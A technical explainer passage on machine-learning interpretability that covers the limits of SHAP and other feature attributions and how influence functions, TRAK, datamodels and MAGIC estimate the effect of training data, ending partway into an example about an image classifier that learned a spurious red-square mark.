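Some versions of SHAP, called conditional, fill in missing features only from cases that match the applicant on the features already included. Any one copy then determines the other nine, so all ten get an equal share of the credit whether the model averages them or uses only the first. The scores become stable because they depend only on what the model does with realistic inputs, but nine columns that the second model ignores also get credit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which conditional SHAP gave large scores to completely irrelevant features.

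Training data attribution avoids this problem because it scores whole rows, so it does not divide a score among duplicate columns. But it cannot show that ten columns carry one signal, and it can divide a score among duplicate rows.

### Effects that differ between groups

Suppose a feature $x$ raises a score by 1 per unit for half the applicants and lowers it by 1 per unit for the other half. The average gradient is zero, and if the two groups have the same distribution of $x$, the partial dependence curve is flat. If the split is 90 to 10, the average gradient is 0.8, which looks like a fairly strong positive effect but has the wrong sign for one applicant in ten.

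The standard SHAP summary averages the absolute values of the scores, so positive and negative scores don't cancel. But this means a feature that helps half the applicants and hurts the other half can look the same as one that helps everyone. A small effect on everyone can also produce the same average as a large effect on a few.

In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) examined a model that uses 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns at least \$50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by average absolute SHAP score, at 0.73, but were among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower average, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34%. Capital losses ranked eighth by average but second by the range of their scores, because a few people had extremely large losses.

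In a preliminary study by Okeson and colleagues, all ten developers used the standard average ranking somewhere in their work. In a follow-up, seven of them also saw rankings by range, by range without outliers, and by how often a feature was in the top three. They became less certain that they understood the model, as the researchers had hoped. One found a group of patients with an implausible diastolic blood pressure below 20. Several worried that comparing four rankings would take too long.

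A more thorough method is to explain groups of similar cases, or cohorts, separately. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that predicts disease risk from age and family history. Age matters more overall, but both features matter for young patients with a strong family history. Only age matters for young and middle-aged patients with a weaker family history. Neither feature matters for older patients, because no small change in either would alter the prediction.

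SHAP scores depend partly on the model's behaviour outside a cohort, so averaging existing scores within each cohort is not enough. If a model has only one feature, a case's SHAP score is its prediction minus the average prediction over the background data. Changing how the model treats people far outside the cohort changes that average, and so changes the cohort's scores even though its predictions stay the same. Meng and colleagues therefore recompute the scores using only cases from inside the cohort. They then redraw the cohorts so that members have similar scores, and repeat the two steps until the grouping stops improving.

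Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, search directly for groups in which a feature's importance is unusual. They define the feature importance disparity as the absolute difference between a feature's importance in a subgroup and its importance in the whole dataset. In the version they use most, both quantities are averages per person:

$$\left|\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{X \in g} F'(f_j, X) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{X} F'(f_j, X)\right|.$$

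Here $g$ is the subgroup, $n$ is the number of people in the dataset, and $F'(f_j, X)$ is the score that a method such as SHAP or LIME gives feature $j$ for person $X$. Combinations of race, sex, age and other protected attributes define too many subgroups to check one by one, so the algorithm turns the search into a series of classification problems that standard software can handle.

A feature's average importance across a dataset can hide a subgroup in which the feature matters much more. For a model that predicts reoffending from the COMPAS dataset, the average LIME score of age was 0.0009 overall but −0.14 in a subgroup of about 5% of the data, defined mainly by Native American ethnicity. For a model that predicts income, the average was −0.0007 overall but −0.11, roughly 157 times as large, in a subgroup that made up about a fifth of the data and differed mainly in marital status.

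In another COMPAS example, the number of prior offences had a much higher SHAP importance for a subgroup made up largely of Native American and African American men. Training a separate model for that subgroup raised accuracy for its members by 7% and lowered their false positive rate by 7.5%. Chang and colleagues caution that a disparity in importance does not prove bias, since the feature may simply be correlated with the attributes that define the group.

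The search identifies the group and the feature but does not explain why the model treats the group differently. Training data attribution can help explain this if the analyst scores past cases by their effect on the subgroup's predictions, because the most influential cases may share a source or a labelling error. Averaging those effects over everyone would again hide differences between groups, because a past loan that raises one group's scores and lowers another's by the same total amount would have an average effect of zero.

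### Features that remove noise

A feature can be important to a model without telling it anything about the outcome. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start from a case with a label $z$ that is either −1 or 1. The first feature is the label plus noise, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and the second is the noise alone, $x_2 = \eta$. The second feature is independent of the label, so a model that had nothing else could do no better than chance. But a model with both can subtract the noise and recover the label perfectly:

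$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z.$$

Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. The model's gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. If the labels are balanced and the noise has variance 1, shuffling $x_1$ raises the mean squared error by 4, and shuffling $x_2$ raises it by 2. With a noise variance of 9, the increases are 20 and 18, so the two features look almost equally important.

In a medical example from Haufe, Wilming and colleagues' *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model uses age to adjust the blood pressure reading, so age receives a high score. A doctor could wrongly conclude that the disease is related to age. If the feature were a protected attribute such as sex, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model treats it as evidence about the outcome. Haufe and colleagues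 propose that a method should give a feature a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. They list SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and counterfactual explanations among the methods that violate this condition. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already reported poor results for many popular methods on simulated data of this kind.

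The score of −1 describes the function correctly, because raising $x_2$ by 1 lowers the output by 1. But it misleads a reader who takes it as a fact about the disease, or who hopes to change the outcome by changing the feature. Many people read importance scores that way, so the warning is justified.

The proposed condition is too strict as a general definition of importance, though. Each bit in XOR is also independent of the target, so a method that satisfied the condition would have to give both bits a score of zero, although together they determine the output. The 2021 paper defined importance for linear data and left nonlinear cases to later work.

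The repairs have the same limitation. One of them, which Wilming and colleagues call the pattern approach, replaces a linear model's weights with the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the example, it gives 1 to the informative feature and 0 to the suppressor. But it would also give 0 to both XOR bits.

Li and Ting propose a distribution-based score that compares, for each feature, how common the applicant's value is among cases the model puts in the same class and among cases it puts in other classes. A suppressor has the same distribution in both sets, so it scores about zero. Each XOR bit also scores about zero, because the method examines one feature at a time. An advantage of the method is that it never runs the model on artificial inputs. In tests on ten datasets, Li and Ting masked features in order of their scores and measured the effect on the model's output.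 One of their two versions came first or second on nine of the datasets. However, masking replaces real values with random ones, so the test measures the model's behaviour on the kind of artificial input that their definition of a valid explanation excludes.

Conditional SHAP does not solve the suppressor problem either. At $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = -1$, the model outputs 1. Neither value alone makes either label more likely if the noise is symmetric, but together they determine the label, so conditional SHAP gives each feature an attribution of 0.5.

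Training data attribution would not identify a suppressor. An influential training case contains values for both features and a label, but doesn't show that one feature serves only to correct the other. The training data themselves are more useful than scores for individual examples, because an analyst can check directly whether age is associated with the disease. Haufe and colleagues argue that model weights cannot be interpreted without such knowledge. If the two features were independent, the same weights would have a different meaning, because each feature would carry its own information about the target.

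### What SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot guarantee

The examples so far are specific cases that an analyst might hope to avoid. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores for an input add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline distribution. It is *linear* if, when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

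The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the model responds to feature $j$ within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. She has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, each stated as an exact function $g^{(0)}$ or $g^{(1)}$ on that interval. She sees only the feature scores and may apply any decision rule to them, including one that involves a coin toss. Her specificity is the probability that she accepts $g^{(0)}$ when it is true, for whichever model makes this probability lowest. Her sensitivity is the corresponding probability for $g^{(1)}$. For every complete and linear method and every decision rule,

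$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin, fair or biased, achieves equality. The scores therefore provide no guarantee of doing better than random guessing.

The result holds under two conditions. First, the feature must be able to take values beyond both ends of the interval, and the baseline distribution must put some probability on such values. Second, for each hypothesis, the class of possible models must include every model that follows the hypothesis on the interval, whatever values the other features take, and that consists of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition when the hypotheses are piecewise linear. Linear models do not, and the methods work correctly for them.

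A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the feature's current value is 0 and the baseline is a single case at −5. Between −0.5 and 0.5, model A rises with slope 1 and model B falls with slope −1. Both output 0 at the current value. Below −0.5, each follows a straight line to an output of −1 at the baseline. The only complete score for both models is therefore $0 - (-1) = 1$. A user who concludes that raising the feature will raise the output is right about A but wrong about B. More generally, changing the function far from the current value can produce any score without changing the function nearby.

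The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that the scores are useless for the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, as it would be to a watermark or a blurred background that the model had learned to use. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because both questions are about behaviour near the input. On images, every method was close to guessing. The tabular networks were small and the image datasets were standard benchmarks, so the results do not establish how often the methods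 fail elsewhere, but they do show that the methods can fail on trained networks as well as on contrived functions.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model on the inputs that answer it. Flipping one bit at $(1,1)$ and running the model once distinguishes XOR from the additive model, which SHAP scores could not do. A lender might ask whether an extra £2,000 of income would raise an applicant's score, and one more run with the higher income answers that.

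A harder question is whether the output changes anywhere within a range. Suppose that the output cannot change by more than $L$ per unit of the feature, and that the user wants to detect any change of at least $\varepsilon$ over a range of length $\delta$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that $n$ randomly chosen queries give no false alarms and detect a real change with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

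The formula works because an output that changes gradually differs from its starting value over a stretch of the range, where random queries are likely to land. With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five queries detect the change about 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting the change more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 queries.

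Training data attribution is no better at answering questions like these. The theorem does not cover it, because it scores examples rather than features, but a training example shows only the label for another input, not how the trained model would respond to a change in this one.

Direct queries have limits that no improvement to feature-based methods can remove. Like feature scores, they cannot distinguish two training sets that produce the same function. The analyst must also know what to vary, and some patterns in the training data do not appear in the input she wants to explain.

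## How the influence of training data is computed, and where the estimates fail

Retraining a model once for every record in a large training set takes too long. Some methods therefore retrain on a limited number of subsets, and others estimate a record's effect from gradients without retraining.

### Retraining without a record or a group of records

A leave-one-out test can underestimate the influence of duplicate records, as in the earlier nearest-neighbour example. Suppose a ridge model with one feature and $\lambda = 0.01$ is trained on only two copies of the same loan, with input 1 and label 1. The model predicts 0.995 for a new input of 1. With one copy it would predict 0.990, and with neither it would predict 0. Removing either copy alone therefore changes the prediction by about 0.005, although the pair accounts for the entire prediction.

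Deleting every possible combination of records would reveal the pair, but $n$ records have $2^n$ subsets. Brandsæter and Glad avoid this by computing Shapley values for a few groups of records. To score group $k$ for one prediction, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Put the groups in a random order.
2. Train one model on group $k$ and all the groups ahead of it, and another on only the groups ahead of it.
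3. Run both models on the input, and record how much higher the prediction is with group $k$ than without it.
4. Repeat this with $M$ random orders and average the differences.

If the two copies of the loan are in separate groups, the first to be added contributes 0.990 and the second 0.005, so each group scores about 0.4975. If they are in the same group, that group scores 0.995. Either way, the copies no longer look irrelevant. Brandsæter and Glad checked this by splitting a simulated time series into four groups of 100 points and adding a copy of the fourth. They trained a random forest and used 250 random orders per prediction. The two identical groups got the same scores at all 500 test points, apart from small sampling differences.

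A bank could group its loans by month, by income band, or by an attribute that the model never receives, such as sex. The choice matters because the bank cannot tell from a group's score which loans in the group produced it. The bank can also score each group for its effect on the squared error instead of the prediction. A negative score then means that the group makes the model more accurate. Averaging these scores over a test set gives the group's Shapley value for the mean squared error.

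Seven groups give only 128 possible training sets, so the bank could train a model on each and use the stored models to explain every later prediction exactly. Thirty groups give over a billion, so the bank would have to train models on only a sample of them.

A group's Shapley value is not the same as the effect of deleting that group, though. Deleting one copy from the real file would change the prediction by only 0.005. Almost all of the 0.4975 comes from the ordering in which a copy is added first, to an empty file.

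### Datamodels

Datamodels score individual records by retraining on random subsets. Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced them in 2022. The analyst draws many random subsets $S$ of the training set, trains a model on each, and records the prediction for one input. A linear regression then predicts these outputs from which records were present:

$$f_S(x) \approx b + \sum_{i \in S} \tau_i.$$

The coefficient $\tau_i$ is the score of record $i$. Once the regression is fitted, it can predict the result of training on a new subset without training another model. But a file of 50,000 records has 50,000 coefficients for each prediction, and estimating them requires training a very large number of models.

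Suppose each subset includes each of the two copies of the loan with probability one half. The four subsets give predictions of 0, 0.990, 0.990 and 0.995, and the best linear fit has $b \approx 0.25$ and $\tau \approx 0.50$ for each copy. The scores are sensible, but the fit is poor. It predicts 0.25 with no copies, 0.74 with one and 1.24 with both, because a sum cannot represent a case where either copy is enough. Each score would also be 0.50 if both records were necessary, so that the model predicted 1 with both and 0 otherwise.

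*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that different ways of combining training groups can produce identical individual scores, and therefore identical additive predictions. In its retraining experiments, the rank correlation between the linear predictions and the actual outcomes was only 0.34 with the data divided into eight groups and 0.03 with twelve. The twelve-group result comes from two training seeds, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens.

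### The influence function

To derive the influence function, Koh and Liang start from parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss, and then give a record $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. At the new minimum $\theta_\epsilon$ the gradient is zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i;\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

This equation has to remain true as $\epsilon$ changes, so the derivative of its left side with respect to $\epsilon$ is also zero. At $\epsilon = 0$ this gives

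$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how the loss curves around its minimum. Any penalty on the weights counts as part of the loss. By the chain rule, the prediction for $x$ changes at the rate

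$$\frac{df(x;\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla_\theta f(x;\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes the record. If the prediction changes at a constant rate as $\epsilon$ goes from 0 to $-1/n$, the leave-one-out effect is $1/n$ times this derivative. Replacing $f$ with the loss on a test example gives the record's influence on that loss.

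In ridge regression, where the exact effect can be computed, the estimate for record $i$ is $\alpha_i\,(y_i - f(x_i))$ and the exact effect is $\alpha_i\,(y_i - f_{-i}(x_i))$. The estimate therefore uses the error of a model that has already trained on the record. That error is usually too small, because training on the record pulls the prediction toward its label. In the earlier three-example model, with labels 1, 2 and 1, the estimates are 0.08, 0.33 and 0.50, while the exact effects are 0.1, 1.0 and 1.0.

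The ratio of the estimate to the exact effect is $1 - h_i$, where $h_i = x_i^\top A\,x_i$ measures how strongly record $i$ determines its own prediction. The $h_i$ add up to at most the number of features. With ten features and a thousand records, they average at most 0.01, so the estimates are very close for most records. The estimates are much too small for unusual records with a large $h_i$, which may be the ones the analyst cares about most.

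The inverse Hessian accounts for how much a change in the parameters would raise the loss on the other records. If $z$ pushes the parameters in a direction where the average loss rises steeply, they move only a little. If the loss is nearly flat in that direction, the same push moves them a long way. Koh and Liang illustrate this with a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without $H^{-1}$, every training image of a 7 appears to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, and every 1 appears to hurt, because pixel values are never negative. With $H^{-1}$, many of the 7s turn out to be harmful. One is an oddly drawn 7 that the model treats as very different from the test image, so training on it makes the model less likely to classify the test image as a 7.

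A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so nobody computes or inverts it directly. Koh and Liang estimate the vector $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta f(x;\hat\theta)$ iteratively, using only products of the Hessian with vectors, each of which takes about as long to compute as a gradient. They calculate this vector once per prediction, then score each training record with one dot product between the vector and the record's gradient. EK-FAC, a more recent method, approximates the curvature separately for each layer.

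In 2017, Koh and Liang compared the estimates with actual leave-one-out retraining for a logistic regression on ten classes of handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified test image, predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. In theory, this is expected because logistic regression with a penalty has a single minimum, which neural networks generally lack.

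### Gradient similarity, TracIn and TRAK

The simplest gradient method takes the dot product of the test example's loss gradient and the training example's. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step that lowers one loss also lowers the other. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients gives their cosine similarity. Both versions are quick to compute, but they leave out the Hessian, which corrects for how much changing the parameters would raise the loss on the other training data.

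TracIn adds up the same dot products over the course of training. A gradient step of size $\eta_t$ on record $z_i$ changes the parameters by $-\eta_t\nabla_\theta \ell(z_i;\theta_t)$, which lowers the loss on a test example $z_*$ by approximately $\eta_t$ times the dot product of the two gradients. The score is the total over the steps that used $z_i$:

$$\sum_{t}\eta_t\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z_*;\theta_t)^\top\nabla_\theta \ell(z_i;\theta_t).$$

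In practice, TracIn sums over a few saved checkpoints. If every step uses the whole training set, two identical records have the same gradients throughout, so TracIn gives them equal scores, and the presence of one doesn't reduce the other's score to zero. TracIn therefore divides up what the model learned among the records rather than estimating the leave-one-out effect. It also ignores how an early training step changes the gradients of all later steps.

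TRAK approximates the network by a linear model. Near the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, the output $m(x;\theta)$ for an input $x$ is roughly linear in the parameters, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta m(x;\hat\theta)$ serves as the feature vector. For a classifier, $m$ is the log-odds of the correct class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that class. The gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix $P$ to get a much shorter vector, $\phi(x) = P^\top\nabla_\theta m(x;\hat\theta)$. This random projection roughly preserves dot products, which are nearly all the method needs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) uses vectors of 2,048 numbers for a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters.

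The score of record $i$ for an input $x_*$ is then

$$\tau_i = \phi(x_*)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(x_i)\,(1-p_i),$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the vectors $\phi(x_i)$ of all the training records. This has the same structure as the estimate for ridge regression. The first three factors correspond to the weight $\alpha_i$, with projected gradients in place of the original features, and $1-p_i$ corresponds to the remaining error. TRAK averages these two parts separately over several trained networks before multiplying them, because the scores from any one network are noisy.

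### The same outliers for many predictions

Influence functions tend to rank the same few records at the top for many different predictions. These records are usually mislabelled or atypical, and the model fits them badly. Their loss gradients are therefore large, and a large gradient has a large dot product with almost any other gradient. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) argues that such records affect the whole model and are therefore a poor explanation of one prediction.

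Suppose $H$ is the identity matrix, an outlier has gradient $(10, 30)$, and two ordinary records have gradients $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. Ignoring signs, for a test example with gradient $(1, 0)$, the outlier scores 10 and the first ordinary record scores 2. For a test example with gradient $(0, 1)$, the outlier scores 30 and the second ordinary record scores 2. The outlier ranks first both times, although an ordinary record matches each test example better.

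Barshan and colleagues correct this by limiting how much the model as a whole may change. They search for the record that can change the test loss the most when its new weight may move the parameters only a fixed distance. Let $g_i$ be the loss gradient of record $i$, and let $I_{*,i} = g_*^\top H^{-1} g_i$ be its influence on test example $*$. The answer to the search is the record with the largest absolute value of

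$$\frac{I_{*,i}}{\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert}.$$

The denominator is the size of the parameter change the record causes. A second version limits the expected change in the model's losses instead of its parameters, and divides by $\sqrt{I_{i,i}}$, where $I_{i,i}$ is the record's influence on its own loss. Both versions in effect replace a dot product with a cosine, so only the direction of a record's effect on the parameters matters. In the example above, the outlier's score for the first test example drops to $10/31.6 \approx 0.32$, while the matching ordinary record scores 1.

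Barshan and colleagues tested both kinds of score on an image classifier, taking the five training images with the most positive influence for each of 10,000 test images. Ordinary influence functions returned only 4,869 distinct images, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.51. Relative influence returned about 26,430 distinct images, with an average probability of 0.93. They also retrained a logistic regression on handwritten digits without the top-ranked training image for each of 100 test images. Removing the images chosen by relative influence changed the model as a whole about a tenth as much as removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions.

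The correction was designed to produce that last result, so the result does not show that relative influence is more accurate. Dividing by the record's overall effect makes the score a worse estimate of what would happen if someone deleted the record. Ordinary scores are better for an engineer looking for labelling errors, because she wants to find outliers that distort thousands of predictions. Relative influence is more useful to an applicant who asks which past cases bear on her own.

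### Facts that many documents repeat

The factor that pushes outliers up the list also pushes well-learned records down it. If a language model gives the next word a probability $p$ close to 1, the usual training loss, $-\log p$, has a gradient close to zero. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compare this loss with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and show that

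$$\nabla_\theta\big(-\log p\big) = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big).$$

So the better a model has learned a fact, the less a gradient method can see of the words that taught it.

Yu and colleagues measured the consequences by fine-tuning the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts. In one task, the documents describe functions that always return a fixed value, and the test question asks for a function's output in a format that none of the training documents about that function use. The model can only have learned the answer from the documents that describe the function, so those are the correct ones to retrieve. If there are $N$ of them, recall is the share that appear among the $N$ highest-scoring documents.

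TRAK's recall was about 0.9 with one document per fact but below 0.1 with fifty, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the format of the question reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. On a second task, in which the model learned rules for sorting objects into queues, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. BM25, a search method that only compares words, did well in all of these tests, though the invented names made matching easy.

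When fifty documents state a fact, a gradient method should still rank them above irrelevant documents. Removing any one of the fifty changes almost nothing, so a good estimate of its leave-one-out effect should be close to zero, but the effect of removing an irrelevant document should be even smaller. Redundancy alone therefore shouldn't cause the low recall. Yu and colleagues recovered most of the fifty without changing the data. They switched the loss to the negative log-odds and averaged only the ten highest-scoring words in each document, instead of all of them. In a setting with fifty documents per fact and distracting documents, the recall of the plain dot product was 0.01. Choosing the top words raised it to 0.30, switching the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the combination raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

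Retrieving the right document does not prove that it caused the answer, so Yu and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked documents from an existing fact-tracing dataset and retrained. A larger drop in factual accuracy means the method found documents the model needed. With the new loss, the drop at the largest removal grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK. With the new loss and top-word selection together, it grew from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the plain dot product. Selecting the top words mattered much less in this test, so the new loss seems to be the more general improvement. Both tests used fine-tuned models and short factual answers, and the results may differ for long generated texts.

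### Networks with more than one solution

The derivation of the influence function assumes that the loss has only one minimum and that training reaches it. A neural network's loss has many minima, and training often stops before reaching any of them. In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

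Bae, Ng and colleagues replied in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that the estimates approximate the effect of continuing training from the current parameters with less weight on the record, rather than the effect of retraining from scratch. The continued training would also penalize moving far from the network's current predictions and parameters.

The difference can be large even in a model with one parameter $\theta$ that outputs $\theta$ itself. Suppose the loss from most of the data is $(\theta^2-1)^2$, which has minima at $-1$ and $1$, and one more record adds $-0.16\,\theta$. Training has settled at about 1.02. The influence function predicts that removing the record will lower the output by about 0.02, which is correct if training continues from 1.02. If training restarts from a random point, it may end at $-1$, which lowers the output by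 about 2.

Koh and Liang tested their influence estimates on a neural network by removing a training image and continuing from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps, rather than retraining from scratch. They also replaced the loss with a convex approximation around those parameters. The Hessian of a partly trained network may have negative eigenvalues, meaning that the loss curves downward in some directions, and the influence formula then makes no sense.

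The reply convincingly explains what the estimates mean, but it also limits their use. They can help an analyst find the records that the present network relies on, but a bank that plans to delete some records and train a new network can't rely on them to predict what the new network will do.

### Randomness between training runs

Two networks trained on the same file usually differ, because training starts from random parameters and processes the data in a random order. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the error of any attribution method $\hat f$ into two parts. For a given training set,

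$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big],$$

where the averages are over random choices in training. A better method can reduce the first term. The second is the variance between runs, which no method can predict from the data. In the example with two minima, an analyst who retrained once and saw the output fall from 1.02 to $-1$ could not tell whether the missing record or the new starting point was responsible.

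One response is to estimate the average over many training runs, which describes the training procedure rather than any particular network. Ilyas and Engstrom propose holding the starting point and the order of the data fixed, so that the output depends only on which records are present. An auditor is more likely to want this kind of estimate, because it describes the network that made the decision. It is also harder to produce, since a method that works for every individual network can also give the average, but the average does not describe each network.

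### Checking estimates against retrained models

The standard test of an attribution method checks how well its scores predict the outputs of networks trained on random subsets of the training data. An analyst trains a network on each subset and records its output for one test example. She then predicts each output by adding up the scores of the training records in that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test examples. A Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so a score of 1 means that the method ranked the subsets perfectly, even if its predicted outputs are far too large or too small.

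Randomness in training lowers the score of every method, including a perfect one. Vary and colleagues show that if the analyst averages $R$ training runs for each subset, and the variance between runs is $\lambda$ times the variance between subsets, an ordinary (Pearson) correlation shrinks by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

They estimate a typical $\lambda$ of 3.43 for a small image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, 0.19 for a language model that judges whether a sentence answers a question, and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. At these values, a perfect method would score about 0.48 on the image classifier with one run per subset and about 0.77 with five. On GPT-2 with five runs, it would score 0.96. A modest published score on CIFAR-10 may therefore be due as much to noise in the test as to the method. Vary and colleagues correct for this noise by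 estimating it from as few as two runs per subset. They also remove a smaller bias that comes from ranking only a limited number of subsets.

Even with such corrections, the test rarely shows what happens when all the records that carry the same information are removed, because random subsets rarely omit them all. If each subset keeps half of the file, about one in a thousand omits every copy of a record that appears ten times. If each subset removes only 1%, about one in ten thousand omits both copies of a record that appears twice. A method can therefore score almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the effect of deleting all of a bank's loans from one branch.

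### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent advance is MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom published in 2025. It computes the exact derivative of an output with respect to the weight of every training record, without assuming that the network is at a minimum. It starts with the gradient of the output at the final parameters and works backward through the whole training run. At each step, it calculates how much the output depends on the weights of the records used in that step and on the parameters before it. It then uses the gradient for those parameters to repeat the calculation at the preceding step. Adding up the contributions from all steps gives the exact influence function. Unlike TracIn, MAGIC includes the effect of early steps on later ones.

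When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training images from CIFAR-10, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the actual losses in size, not just in rank.

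These tests hold all the random choices fixed, which removes the noise that lowers the scores in other tests. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the measurement with 300 retrained models and got somewhat lower values for images:

| Method and test | Share of data removed | Random choices | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text (Vary and colleagues) | 50% | averaged over five runs | 0.46 |
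| MAGIC, CIFAR-10 (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 1% | fixed | 0.96 |
| MAGIC, CIFAR-10 (Chen and colleagues) | 1% | fixed | 0.91 |
| MAGIC, CIFAR-10 (Chen and colleagues) | 5% | fixed | 0.78 |
| MAGIC, small language model fine-tuned on stories (Chen and colleagues) | 1% or 5% | fixed | above 0.99 |

EK-FAC's 0.46 is not directly comparable with the other rows, because removing half of the data is a much larger change than removing 1%. MAGIC estimates effects by extending a straight line from the full training set, so its accuracy declines as more data is removed and the true effect curves away from that line. The story model showed no decline when 5% was removed, perhaps because fine-tuning changes a pretrained network less than training an image classifier from scratch.

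An exact derivative does not solve the problem of duplicates. In the model with two copies of a loan, the derivative of the prediction with respect to each copy's weight is 0.0025. A linear extrapolation therefore predicts that removing both copies will lower the prediction by 0.005, but it falls by 0.995. MAGIC, which computes this derivative and adds up the results, would make the same error, as would any other method that scores each record's influence separately and sums the scores.

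MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in a record's weight must not make the derivative jump. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training normally for a few hundred steps and attributing only what happens afterward often fixes this, but the scores then leave out whatever the network learned in those first steps.

The method needs a separate pass back through training for every prediction it explains. SPELL, a method by Chen and colleagues, needs fewer passes because one pass can measure any weighted combination of predictions. It chooses informative combinations and uses them to estimate the influence on each prediction. With 100 passes for 500 predictions and 1% of the data removed, SPELL's correlation was 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the story model. With 50 passes, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.39. So the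 near-perfect accuracy is currently practical only for explaining a few predictions.

Almost all of this evidence comes from small networks or from fine-tuning, where retraining hundreds of times is feasible. There is much less evidence from language models trained from scratch. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) retrained its models without the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked training samples, at most 0.6% of the data, and measured how much less likely each of four generated texts became. The accuracy of any attribution method is essentially unknown for the largest commercial models, because nobody can afford to repeat their training runs even a few times.

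## Patterns in the training data that the explained input does not show

Feature methods score the parts of one input, so they work best when the cause of the prediction is in that input. But a model may classify a sheep as a cow because the picture lacks a mark that the sheep in the training set had, or assign an applicant a smaller loan because of an attribute that her application does not mention. The training data can then hold evidence that the input does not contain. An analyst may not need influence scores to find that evidence, because she can also try the model on other inputs or look through the training data.

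### A mark that is missing from the picture

Bacha and George added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep, then fine-tuned an image classifier to tell sheep from cows. The classifier learned to use the square as the sign of a sheep, so it often misclassified sheep as cows in the test images, which had no square.

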